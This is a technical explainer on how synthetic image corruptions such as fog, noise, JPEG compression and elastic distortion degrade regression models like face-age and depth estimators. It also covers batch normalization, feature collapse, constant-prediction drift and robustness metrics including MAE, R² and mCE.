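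This matters for depth estimation because haze is a cue to distance. If a model could estimate t for some part of the image, it could calculate the distance as d = −ln(t)/β, but only if it also had β, because fog twice as thick at half the distance gives the same t. Without β, haze still indicates which of two objects is farther away, but not how many metres away either is. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) notes that β values are not comparable across studies. Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with simulated fog, measures depth in metres and uses β up to 0.02, while another study uses a different depth scale and β from 2 to 4.

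Real fog could also mislead a depth model trained only on clear days. The model may have learned that pale, low-contrast objects are far away, like hills on the horizon, so it might overestimate the distance to a car in fog. The benchmark can't test for this because its haze is unrelated to distance. *RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the same type of fog, generated with the imagecorruptions library, in its benchmark of depth models. Its fog scores therefore measure how well the models handle low contrast and random pale patches, but not whether they can use real haze or are misled by it.

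Ignoring distance does little harm in portraits, since all parts of a face are about equally far from the camera. The fog's density is less realistic, because real fog would reduce the contrast of a face one metre away to 25% only if visibility were about two metres.

The optical law requires a depth map, which gives the distance at every pixel, and ordinary photo collections such as ImageNet don't include one. *SynFog* points out that even when depth maps are available, errors in them can leave holes and sudden jumps in the simulated fog, as in Foggy Cityscapes. ImageNet-3DCC, a later dataset of corruptions that use scene geometry, makes its fog with a standard optical model (Brahma and Rai, 2022, *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation*).

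### Contrast and brightness

The contrast function pulls every value toward the image's average:

x′ = c · (x − μ) + μ

The contrast corruption computes the average μ separately for red, green and blue, then multiplies each pixel's distance from μ by a factor c. At level 5, c is 0.05, so if the average is 0.5, black rises from 0 to 0.475 and white falls from 1 to 0.525. The image becomes almost uniformly its average colour, often a dull grey or brown.

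On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the whole image now lies between about 121 and 134. Rounding to whole numbers leaves only about 13 shades in each colour channel, so any two shades that were fewer than 20 steps apart may become identical. A wrinkle that was 10 steps darker than the skin around it is now only half a step darker, and rounding may remove it. Without rounding, dividing by c would restore the original image exactly.

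Contrast and fog both shrink the differences within the scene. At level 1, both leave 40% of the original contrast. At level 5, the contrast function leaves 5% and fog leaves 25%, but fog also adds the cloud pattern. Either one could therefore cause larger errors, depending on whether faint detail or false brightness patterns affect a model's predictions more.

The brightness function converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where the value V is the largest of its three colour numbers. It then adds a fixed amount b:

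V′ = min(V + b, 1)

At level 5, b is 0.5, so a dark grey of 0.2 becomes 0.7 and every grey above 0.5 becomes white. Coloured areas keep their hue and saturation but can lose their shading. For example, a patch of skin might have red, green and blue values of 0.72, 0.48 and 0.36, and a shaded patch beside it might have 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. The function turns both into 1, 0.67 and 0.50, so the shadow disappears.

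Unlike the contrast function, the brightness function preserves differences between dark greys. For example, it can change 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.9. The damage depends on the photograph, so an underexposed portrait may lose nothing at level 3, while a bright one can lose much of its skin shading. The saturate function fades colours at levels 1 and 2 and strengthens them at levels 3 to 5.

### Snow and frost

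The code makes snow by filling a layer with random values, enlarging it so that each flake covers several pixels, and setting every value below a cut-off to zero. About 9% of the original random values exceed the cut-off at level 1, and about 16% at level 5. It then smears the remaining flakes into streaks and adds them to the image twice, the second time upside down. In YAMLE's version, the streaks are closer to horizontal than vertical.

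The snow function also whitens the whole picture to imitate the pale light of a snowy day. At level 5, this whitening alone raises black to about 0.22. The snow corruption therefore tests a model on lower contrast in dark areas as well as on parts hidden by flakes.

Frost is a weighted sum of the image and a random crop from a photograph of ice:

x′ = min(w₁ · x + w₂ · F, 1)

At level 5, the weights are 0.6 for the image and 0.75 for the frost photograph F. Where F is pure white, any part of the image brighter than about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale also becomes white and loses its detail. Where F is black, the image only gets darker. The damage is therefore very uneven. In a portrait, one crop of F can hide an eye, while another might hide only some background.

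Kong and colleagues say a blur with an irregular kernel can model frost, and real ice on a lens probably does blur the view. The formula above adds no blur, so the detail between the crystals stays sharp. They left snow, frost and fog out of their indoor depth benchmark because these rarely occur indoors.

Spatter is another overlay, with pale blue-green water drops at levels 1 to 3 and brown mud at levels 4 and 5.

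### JPEG compression

JPEG saves space by storing fine detail only roughly. It first separates the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. From every value in a block, it subtracts 128, so that mid-grey becomes 0. A discrete cosine transform then turns the 64 values f into 64 coefficients F:

F(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ f(x, y) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

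The sum runs over all the pixels in the block. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for every other input. Each coefficient measures the strength of one wave pattern within the block, much as the Fourier transform does for a whole image. F(0, 0) is eight times the block's average brightness, and higher u and v correspond to finer patterns.

No information has been lost so far, apart from small rounding errors. The loss comes when the encoder divides each coefficient by its step size, listed in a quantization table, and rounds the result to a whole number. A coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero. The encoder stores the rounded numbers, and the decoder multiplies each one by its step size to approximate the original coefficient.

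In the usual table for brightness, the steps range from 10 to 121 and are generally larger for finer patterns. For quality settings below 50, the standard software multiplies the table by 50 divided by the quality. The multiplier is 2 at level 1 (quality 25) and about 7.1 at level 5 (quality 7). At level 5, a step of 16 becomes about 114, so any coefficient with that step and a magnitude below about 57 rounds to zero. The usual format caps steps at 255, which the largest would otherwise exceed.

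The step for F(0, 0) is one of those that grow from 16 to 114. Since this coefficient is eight times the average, the average brightness of each block can only change in jumps of about 14 on the scale of 0 to 255. Suppose two neighbouring blocks on a smoothly lit cheek have averages of 134 and 136:

- For the first block, the coefficient is 8 × (134 − 128) = 48. This is less than 57, so it becomes 0, and the decoded average is 128.
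- For the second block, the coefficient is 8 × (136 − 128) = 64. This rounds to one step of 114, and the decoded average is about 142.

The difference has grown from 2 to 14, along a straight line where the face has no edge. Jumps like this cause the block edges in heavily compressed pictures.

The same rounding creates flat patches. The step for vertical stripes with one and a half cycles across the block also grows from 16 to 114, so the compression deletes these stripes if they vary by less than about 10 brightness levels on either side of the average. For the finest vertical stripes, the limit is about 22 levels. Much of the texture of skin or asphalt is fainter than that, so many blocks keep only their average and turn into uniform squares. Near strong edges, the rounding removes some coefficients but not others, which leaves faint ripples.

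JPEG compression removes real detail, as blur does, and adds false detail, as noise does, though the false edges lie on a regular grid. The effect depends on the object's size in pixels. A portrait 224 pixels wide is 28 blocks across, so the outline of the face survives fairly well. A distant car of 10 by 10 pixels covers little more than the area of one block, and compression can reduce it to a few crude patches.

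### Pixelation

Pixelation shrinks the image, averaging neighbouring pixels, and then enlarges it again without smoothing. At level 5, the scale is 0.25, so an image 224 pixels wide shrinks to 56 pixels. Each 4-by-4 square of the enlarged image then has a single colour, leaving one sixteenth as many values as in the original.

The squares in a pixelated image are smaller than JPEG blocks, but each is a single color. Patterns that repeat in fewer than 8 pixels can't appear at their true spacing. Level 5 defocus blur cancels even patterns that repeat every 16 pixels, so pixelation preserves more medium-sized detail, but it turns slanted lines, such as the edge of a jaw, into staircases.

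### Elastic transformation and labels tied to position

Elastic transformation leaves colours and contrast nearly unchanged and moves the content instead. After the random stretch and tilt of the whole picture, it gives each pixel p a small random displacement Δ, smoothed so that neighbouring pixels move together:

x′(p) = x(p + Δ(p))

At level 5, on a 224-pixel image, the ripples typically move points by about 2 pixels in each direction. The stretch moves the centre of the image by an average of about 15 pixels both horizontally and vertically at level 2, compared with 1.5 pixels at level 5. These figures come from the settings in YAMLE's code, and other versions may differ.

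If a picture shifts by 15 pixels but a keypoint (the recorded position of a body joint) stays the same, a perfect model gets an error of 15 pixels.

In a depth map, the false errors concentrate at the edges of objects. For example, suppose a lamppost stands 10 metres away in front of a building 50 metres away, and a distortion shifts the post sideways by its own width. The label where the post used to be is still 10 metres, but the image there now shows the building. A model that correctly predicts 50 metres has an error of 400% of the labelled distance. On a smooth road surface, the same shift would change the correct distance only slightly.

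Researchers have nevertheless used this corruption for such tasks. Kong and colleagues included it in both of their depth datasets, and *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) applied all 15 corruption types to three keypoint datasets. On one of these, the MPII dataset of photographs of everyday activities, the pose network HRNet-W32 scored 90.3 on clean images and 89.5 under elastic transformation, averaged over the five levels. The MPII score counts a joint as correct if the prediction falls within a tolerance that depends on head size, and the distortion evidently moved few joints farther than that.

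On COCO, another photo collection, elastic transformation lowered the same type of network's score from 74.4 to 60.5. The COCO score is an average over several tolerances, some very strict, so small shifts could lower it more. But pixelation, which doesn't move anything, lowered the score to 59.4. The drop under elastic transformation may reflect real mistakes by the model, false labels, or both.

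Zoom blur also shifts image content away from its labels. At level 5, it smears a joint 100 pixels from the centre into a streak from 100 to 130 pixels, with an average position of about 114. The label stays at 100, so a model that predicts the middle of the streak is off by about 14 pixels. HRNet-W32 scored only 19.2 on COCO under zoom blur, its lowest result for any of the 15 corruption types. Most of that drop probably comes from the blur itself, but misplaced labels may have added to it.

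A tester can correct the labels for elastic transformation by moving them in the same way as the image. YAMLE's function returns only the finished image, so the tester must change the code to return the stretch and the displacements too. With zoom blur, no single position is correct, so the tester has to choose one, such as the middle of the streak. For tasks that depend on position, it is simpler to leave both corruptions out of the average and report them separately.

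## How a corrupted image leads a regression model to a wrong number

The last layer of a regression model receives features, not pixels, so a corruption can change the answer only by moving the features. Let z be the feature vector of a clean image and z′ the feature vector of the same image after corruption. Subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the constant b and leaves

ŷ′ − ŷ = w · (z′ − z)

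The change in the answer therefore depends on how far the features move and in which direction.

### Which movements change the answer

An invented age model has only two features, with weights w = (4, 3) and b = 10. It predicts 4 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 10 = 36 years for a clean face with features (5, 2). If a corruption moves the features to (4, 2), the prediction falls to 32. If it moves them to (2, 6) instead, five times as far, the prediction is still 8 + 18 + 10 = 36. Only the part of a movement along w changes the prediction, and this second movement is orthogonal to w, so the loss through one weight cancels the gain through the other.

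A classifier has more protection because it computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest one, so a movement changes the label only if another class's score becomes the highest. If the correct class leads by 5 points and a corruption cuts the lead to 1, the model is less confident but the label is still right. A regression model has no such margin, but a small movement can only cause a small error in its output, while the same movement can change a classifier's label if two classes were nearly tied.

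A random movement of the 2,048 features would typically have only about 2% of its possible effect on the answer, because a random direction in that space is almost orthogonal to w (the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.02). Corruptions don't move features at random, though. Across three datasets, Adachi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 between how much clean features vary along each of their 100 main directions and how strongly the last layer weights that direction. So the directions in which clean images differ most are also the ones that affect the answer most. A corruption that imitates or hides an ordinary difference between faces, such as skin texture, probably moves the features along these directions.

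Nguyen and colleagues derived a limit on how far the average prediction can drift. They model the clean and corrupted features as bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and measure the mismatch D between them with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. In slightly simplified notation, their result is

|average ŷ′ − average ŷ| ≤ √(2D) · S

In this model, S is the standard deviation of the predictions on clean images. If clean predictions vary by 18 years and D is 0.02, the average prediction can drift by at most 3.6 years. The limit is less useful for severe corruptions, because D adds up mismatches over all feature directions and can become very large. It also covers only the average, so a corruption that makes half the faces look older and the other half younger could leave the average unchanged and still cause large errors.

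### Batch normalization and stale statistics

Most convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, rescale their internal values with batch normalization. For a filter response a, the layer computes

BN(a) = γ · (a − m) / s + β

During training, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's responses over the current batch of images, and the network learns the scale γ and the shift β. The layer also keeps running averages of m and s, which it uses for every image after training. These averages therefore describe clean images even when the camera delivers foggy ones. The next step is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

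A small invented network shows how stale statistics can change a prediction. Its first filter subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, so it responds to the edges of dark lines in the skin. It gives 0 on a smooth cheek, 0.2 on a cheek with some lines and 0.4 on one with deep lines. The first layer normalises this output with a stored mean and standard deviation of 0.2, γ = 1 and β = 1. The second layer normalises the first one's output with a stored mean and standard deviation of 1, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. Both layers end in a ReLU, and the last layer multiplies the result by 20 and adds 20 to get an age. The corruptions use the benchmark's level 5 settings for large images, without clipping or rounding, and the noise rows give averages over many random draws.

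| Stage | Smooth | Some lines | Deep lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first layer, clean | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After first layer, low contrast | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| After first layer, noise | 1.07 | 1.65 | 2.36 |
| After second layer, clean | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After second layer, low contrast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After second layer, noise | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.86 |
| Predicted age, clean | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Predicted age, low contrast | 20 | 20 | 20 |
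| Predicted age, noise | 31 | 43 | 57 |

The contrast function multiplies every difference between pixels by 0.05, so the filter responses shrink from 0, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The layer still subtracts 0.2 and divides by 0.2, as it would for responses in the usual range, so all three faces give nearly the same value. These values are so far below the second layer's stored mean that the ReLU sets all three to 0, and the model predicts 20 years for everyone. If the first layer used the mean and standard deviation of the low-contrast images instead, it would output about 0, 1 and 2 again.

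Noise adds an independent random value to each pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the noise in the difference between two pixels has a standard deviation of about 0.54. Dividing by the stored 0.2 raises this to 2.7. On the smooth cheek, the value before the ReLU therefore varies widely around an average of 0. The ReLU sets the negative values to 0 and keeps the positive ones, which raises the average to 1.07. Later layers average over many positions in the image, which reduces the variation but leaves the average too high. As a result, the model predicts a higher age for all three faces, with an increase of 11 years for the smooth one.

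The stored standard deviation of 0.2 is about 20 times too large for the low-contrast images and only about a third of the right value for the noisy ones, so no single value would suit both. *Covariance-Aware Feature Alignment with Pre-computed Source Statistics for Test-Time Adaptation* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Kumagai, 2022) reports a consistent result for classifiers. After adaptation, the remaining gap between clean and corrupted features was larger when the test images contained many types of corruption than when they contained only one.

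*Test-time Correlation Alignment* (2025) provides direct evidence that stale statistics matter in real classifiers. It lists the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier on all 15 corruption types, with the stored statistics and with statistics from the corrupted images. The new statistics raised average accuracy from 18% to 32%. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17% under the contrast corruption, from 3% to 16% under Gaussian noise, and from 22% to 39% under zoom blur. It fell only under defocus blur, from 18% to 15%. So the stored statistics cause a substantial part of the damage for most corruption types, but most of the errors remain after they are replaced.

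### How shifts build up over layers

ResNet-50 has dozens of layers, and errors in one layer's output carry into the next. In the invented network, the first layer preserved a small difference between the low-contrast faces (0, 0.05 and 0.10), but the second layer erased it. A deeper network has many more ReLUs that can erase such differences, and once two faces have the same internal values, every later layer produces the same output for both.

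Noise also reduces the differences between faces. After the first layer, the gap between the smooth face and the deeply lined one fell from 2 to about 1.3, because the noise raised the lowest value most. If five successive layers had the same effect, only about 11% of the original gap would remain. Real layers would differ in their effect, since later ones receive partly averaged noise. But the noise has the same statistics in every photograph, so it contributes similarly to the features of every face, and this contribution can outweigh the part that depends on the face.

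*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* measured this kind of drift in classifiers based on Vision Transformers. The paper averaged the internal values over the image after each layer, which gave one vector per layer, and treated the sequence of vectors as a path through the network. It then compared the lengths of the path's steps with the straight-line distance from start to end, and did the same for the angles. The distributions of both measures for corrupted images moved farther from those for clean images with every severity level from 1 to 5.

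Vision Transformers normally use layer normalization, which computes the mean and standard deviation from the current image and stores neither. Stale statistics therefore can't explain the drift in these networks. Batch normalization can make the drift worse, but a corruption also passes from layer to layer in a network without it.

### The few directions a regression model uses

Adachi and colleagues found that the features of regression models vary in surprisingly few directions. They computed the covariance matrix of the features over all training images,

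Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

where z̄ is the average feature vector. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the features vary at all, and those directions span the feature subspace. To compare regression with classification, they also trained classifiers on the same data, dividing continuous targets such as age into classes.

| Data and network | Features | Features that vary, regression | Directions, regression | Directions, classification |
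|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace age, ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,041 | 76 | 1,471 |
| Head angles (Biwi Kinect), ResNet-50, average | 2,048 | 713 | 34.5 | 277 |
| House-number digits (SVHN), ResNet-26 | 2,048 | 353 | 14 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 class number, ResNet | 2,048 | 561 | 50 | 86 |
| California house prices (a table, not images), small network | 100 | 45 | 40 | 100 |
| House-number digits (SVHN), Vision Transformer | 768 | 768 | 503 | 544 |

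In the face-age model, nearly all of the 2,048 features vary from face to face, but they vary together, so 76 numbers are enough to describe the features. Describing the age classifier's features takes 1,471. A likely reason is that the regression model has to arrange faces along only one scale, while a classifier has to separate many classes. Consistent with this, the features of models that predicted all three head angles took 132 or 134 numbers to describe, far more than those of models that predicted a single angle.

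The Vision Transformer is an exception, because its regression version used almost as many directions (503) as its classification version (544). It also predicted better than the ResNet-26 when both were trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, with an R² of 0.66 against 0.41. But the two networks differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the extra directions helped.

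The rank counts a direction even if the features hardly vary along it. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) used a stricter test. They measured how much of the variance lies outside the top t directions, where t is the number of values the model predicts (one for age). In the later layers of a ResNet-34 trained on UTKFace, only a small share of the variance lay outside the top direction. The features of clean faces were therefore close to a straight line, with age increasing from one end to the other. The weights of these layers also pointed along the line.

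If the weights point exactly along the line, a corruption that moves the features at right angles to it doesn't affect the predicted age. A corruption that moves the features along the line does change the prediction, and the corrupted features then look like those of an ordinary face of the wrong age.

Training settings partly determine how narrow the features become. Rangamani and Unal trained networks to predict speed and steering angle from driving-simulator images, using different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The features collapsed onto the target directions at a weight decay of 0.005 but not at 0.0005 or less, although training and test errors were still low at these lower values. Two models that perform equally well on clean images can therefore have very different feature spaces.

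Researchers disagree about whether the narrowing is a good sign. Rangamani and Unal saw a small gap between training and test error in their collapsed models and took this as evidence that the models generalize well. But *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that in five robot-movement tasks, models with more strongly collapsed features had higher test errors. Both comparisons used ordinary test data, so they don't show whether a narrow feature space makes a model more fragile under noise or fog.

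### Corrupted faces that shrink to a point

The narrowing described so far occurs on clean images, and the features still vary with age. Corruption can remove that variation too. Adachi and colleagues plotted the features of clean and corrupted UTKFace images along the two main directions of the clean features. The clean faces formed a broad cloud, but the corrupted ones shrank almost to a single point. The corruption was probably Gaussian noise, which they used in the paper's other analysis of face features.

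If every corrupted face has nearly the same features z, the last layer returns nearly the same age for all of them. By the formula at the start, this age is the average prediction if w · z has the same value as for an average clean face. Otherwise, it is a constant above or below that average, which makes the predictions too high or too low overall.

### The constant-prediction hypothesis

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed a rule for where such constants lie. Many researchers had assumed that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues suggested instead that predictions drift toward the best constant guess, which is the single answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the model had to ignore its input:

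f* = the value of f that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

For squared error, f* is the average training label, so an age model's predictions should drift toward the average age in the training data. For a classifier, f* is the frequency of each class in the training data.

They tested this on eight datasets of images or text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell them apart, and a score of 1 meant it separated them perfectly. As the score rose, the tested models' predictions generally moved closer to the best constant.

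One of the models estimated age from UTKFace face images, predicting both an age and a standard deviation. Kang and colleagues trained it with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, a loss that penalizes errors more when the predicted standard deviation is small. As they increased the blur, the model's predictions approached the best constant. For this loss, the best constant includes the spread of all ages in the training set, so the predicted standard deviation grows as predictions approach it. That increase can serve as a warning to users, which a model trained with plain squared error can't provide.

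Their explanation is that unfamiliar images produce smaller features. A layer multiplies its input φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the image. For familiar images, φ lies mostly in the few directions that W multiplies by large factors. For unfamiliar images, more of φ lies outside those directions, so Wφ is smaller. The next layer then receives a smaller input, and after several layers the output depends mostly on the biases.

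Kang and colleagues checked the steps of this explanation in a small network for handwritten digits and a ResNet for CIFAR-10:

- As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the average size of Wφ fell in the later layers, and it fell more the deeper the layer.
- The share of φ that lay in the main directions of W also fell.
- When they replaced the signal at a late layer with zeros, so that only the biases were left, the output was close to the best constant.

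The first two findings also held for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. A mathematical proof for a simplified kind of network supports the explanation, but it covers classification into two classes, not regression.

### Exceptions to the hypothesis

Kang and colleagues also report two cases in which the hypothesis fails. Adversarial images moved a digit classifier's predictions away from the best constant and made its features larger instead of smaller. The same type of UTKFace age model that had drifted toward the constant under blur moved away from it as impulse noise increased. Its features grew, and it predicted older ages.

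They weren't sure why, but suggested that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The invented network above has this weakness because its filter responds to any difference between neighbouring pixels. The suggestion also fits the opposite results for the two corruptions, since blur weakens the responses of filters that detect fine detail and impulse noise strengthens them.

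Some networks don't settle on a constant. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide ReLU networks without layer normalization, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data. Adding a single layer normalization anywhere in such a network keeps the predictions bounded for every finite training set. In experiments with one input variable, networks without layer normalization continued the last trend in a straight line, while those with it levelled off.

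*Exactness at Inference* (2026) uses this kind of distinction to reconcile the two findings. When an input is far from the training data, the prediction of a regression network with few inputs and no normalization tends to diverge. In a network with many inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, the prediction tends toward a constant determined by little more than the biases, and normalization further limits the internal values. The paper adds that a constant prediction can be more dangerous than a diverging one because it looks plausible. For example, people are less likely to question an age of 33 for every face than an age of 400.

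Ziomek and colleagues also tried their method on UTKFace, training age models on four of the dataset's five ethnicity labels and testing them on the fifth. The best version, with layer normalization before the first of two added layers, reached an R² of 0.47 on the unseen group and 0.68 on the groups it was trained on. All the versions with layer normalization did better on the unseen group than the one without it. The test changed the group of people and did not corrupt the images, so it is only indirect evidence about noise or fog.

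The guarantee doesn't extend to batch normalization with stored statistics. Layer normalization divides by the spread of the current values, so it scales down a signal that has become too large. After training, batch normalization always divides by the same number, so a signal twice as far from the stored mean comes out twice as far from β. Bounded predictions can also be badly wrong. Even an ordinary network can't predict an infinite age from a photograph, because pixel values stay between 0 and 1, but its prediction can be off by decades.

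### When the constant is far from the average

The face-age model of Adachi and colleagues is a difficult case for the hypothesis. Under Gaussian noise, its average error was 32 years, and its squared error was about 3.5 times that of guessing the average age. A nearly constant prediction about 32 years from the average age would produce these scores. The predictions did become nearly constant, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but they were far from the constant that would give the lowest error.

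The two groups' different loss functions may be part of the reason, but they don't by themselves explain why one model would end up 32 years away from the average age. Adachi and colleagues minimized the squared error, while the age model of Kang and colleagues used the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, and the best constant prediction under both losses is the average. Kang and colleagues also saw the drift in models trained with squared error, although those models predicted rewards for choosing a class rather than a quantity such as age.

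Batch normalization may also cause wrong predictions. When a filter's response shrinks to zero, the layer outputs β − γm/s before the ReLU. This value can be large, so a vanishing signal can still push the next layer far from its usual range. In the invented network, the statistics stored during training led the model to predict an age of 20 for every low-contrast face, though its predictions for the three clean faces averaged 33. However, Kang and colleagues found similar trends in feature size whether networks used batch normalization, layer normalization or neither, which counts against this explanation. Those networks classified small images, so the result may not carry over to a ResNet-50 that predicts age.

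The evidence is strongest for the kind of corruption, because Kang and colleagues changed only the corruption and kept the model type, loss and dataset the same. Blur moved the predictions toward the constant, and impulse noise moved them away from it. If the texture explanation also applied to the ResNet-50, noise should make its age predictions too high.

The last layer itself suggests a further explanation, which is an inference from the formula and the training settings and not something that either group measured. When training with squared error finds the best value of b, the average prediction equals the average age ȳ, so

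b = ȳ − w · z̄

The model predicts ȳ if the corrupted features collapse to z̄, the average of the clean features, but it predicts b if they collapse to zero. These predictions are equal only if w · z̄ is zero, which ordinary training doesn't require. A ResNet's features come out of a ReLU, so none are negative, and w · z̄ can easily make up most of the average age while b stays small.

Adachi and colleagues' training settings make a small b likely. They trained for 100 passes through about 19,000 faces in batches of 64, or roughly 30,000 steps. Their optimiser, Adam, usually changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate, here 0.0001, in each step. The last layer of such a network normally starts with b close to 0, so even if every step had pushed b in the same direction, it would have moved only about 3 away. If the model learned ages in plain years, it would give a face whose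 features had vanished an age of about 0 to 3. The average age in UTKFace is about 33, so that prediction would be wrong by 30 years or more on average.

This matches the noise results fairly well. Gaussian, shot and impulse noise gave average errors within about 0.1 years of one another, as we would expect if the model was predicting one fixed value. It doesn't explain the contrast results, where the average error was 40 years, because a constant prediction of 0 would give an average error of only about 33. The low-contrast features must have settled at some other point, perhaps because of the stored statistics.

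The outcome also depends on the individual model. Nguyen and colleagues tested another age model on UTKFace with the same 13 corruption types. Under contrast, its R² was 0.62, compared with −3.9 for the model of Adachi and colleagues. Under pixelation, its R² was −2.1, compared with 0.60 for theirs. So one can't predict from the type of corruption alone whether a given model will collapse, or to which value.

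Recording w · z, b and the size of z separately for a batch of corrupted faces could distinguish between these explanations. If the features have vanished, w · z will be close to 0 and the predicted ages close to b. If the model mistakes noise for wrinkles, w · z will be larger than on clean faces and the predicted ages too high. If stale statistics are responsible, replacing them with those of the corrupted images should spread the features out again.

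## How errors are scored, with a face-age model as the example

Researchers usually report a regression model's errors as a mean absolute error, an R² score, or both. Adachi and colleagues published both for their face-age model under each of 13 corruptions. Readers can use the two together to infer something about how the model failed, as well as how badly.

### MAE, RMSE and R²

For N test images with true values yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ, the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses:

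MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Training minimizes the mean squared error. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is also in years for an age model. RMSE equals MAE if every error has the same size, and is larger otherwise. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, RMSE is about 1.25 times MAE. A higher ratio usually means a few predictions are very far off.

R² compares the model's squared errors with those of always guessing ȳ, the average of the true values:

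R² = 1 − Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

A perfect model scores 1 and the constant guess ȳ scores 0. There is no lower limit.

The table shows five invented models that estimate the ages of three people, who are 10, 30 and 50 years old. Bias is the average prediction minus the average true age.

| Predicted ages | MAE | RMSE | R² | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10, 30, 70 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 0.50 | 6.7 |
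| 30, 30, 30 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 30, 50, 70 | 20 | 20 | −0.50 | 20 |
| 70, 70, 70 | 40 | 43.2 | −6 | 40 |

Two misses of 10 years and one miss of 20 years give the same MAE, but R² is 0.75 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. The better score depends on the use. MAE understates the problem if one very wrong age does more harm than several slightly wrong ones.

R² has no units, so it can be used to compare an age model with a head-angle model, but it also depends on how widely the true values vary in the test set. An RMSE of 10 years gives an R² of 0.75 if the ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, and an R² of 0 if their standard deviation is 10 years.

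Adachi and colleagues, for example, trained models to estimate head angles on images of women and tested them on images of men. For two of the three angles, the MAE was almost the same, at 0.081 and 0.087 radians (about 5 degrees), yet R² was 0.956 for one and 0.481 for the other. The angle with the higher R² probably varied much more between images, so a similar error was a smaller share of its variation. This problem doesn't arise when comparing corruptions of the same test set, because every corrupted copy has the same true values.

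### Splitting R² into bias and scatter

The mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance of the errors, so

R² = 1 − (bias² + variance of the errors) / variance of the true values

The model that predicts 30, 50 and 70 has a bias of 20 years, but its errors don't vary. Subtracting 20 from its predictions would make them all correct, even though its R² is below that of a model that predicts 30 for everyone. A low R² therefore doesn't prove that a model can no longer rank people by age.

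A model that always returns the same number has errors that vary exactly as much as the true values do. If its answer is b away from the average true value, the formula reduces to

R² = −b² / variance of the true values

The model that always predicts 70 has a bias b of 40, and the variance of the ages is 266.7, so the model's R² is −1600 / 266.7 = −6. Correcting the bias would raise it only to 0.

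Adachi and colleagues report an extreme case of this kind in a test on handwritten digits, where the correct answers run from 0 to 9. One adaptation method they tried adjusts the model until it gives similar answers for altered copies of the same image, and a model can meet that goal perfectly by always giving the same answer. The adapted model had an MAE of 75.78, an RMSE of 75.83 and an R² of −685. Since the MAE and RMSE are almost equal, nearly every prediction must have been off by about 76.

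### The benchmark's corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored classifiers by their error rate E, the share of images they misclassify. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog often hides an object's class more than brightness does), so they divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet. For corruption c, with s running over the five severity levels, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

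The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%. On clean images it makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so its advantage is smaller on corrupted images. Its corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass blur. SqueezeNet, a small network, is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but has an mCE of 104.4%, partly because its corruption error for JPEG compression is 134%.

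A classifier can lower its mCE just by making fewer errors everywhere, including on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ (E(s, c) − E_clean) / Σₛ (E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean)

The relative mCE is the average of these values. For ResNet-50 it is 105.0%, which is the 5% larger increase in errors mentioned earlier. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a lower mCE (73.4%) and a much lower relative mCE (92.8%).

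To use these scores for regression, a tester puts MAE in place of the error rate. Suppose an age model has an MAE of 4 years on clean faces and 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years at the five levels of fog. A baseline model has an MAE of 6 on clean faces and 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 in fog. Then:

- The corruption error is (6 + 8 + 10 + 12 + 14) / (8 + 10 + 12 + 14 + 16) = 50/60, or 83%.
- The relative corruption error is (50 − 5 × 4) / (60 − 5 × 6) = 30/30, or 100%.

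The model is two years more accurate than the baseline at every level, but fog adds just as much to its error.

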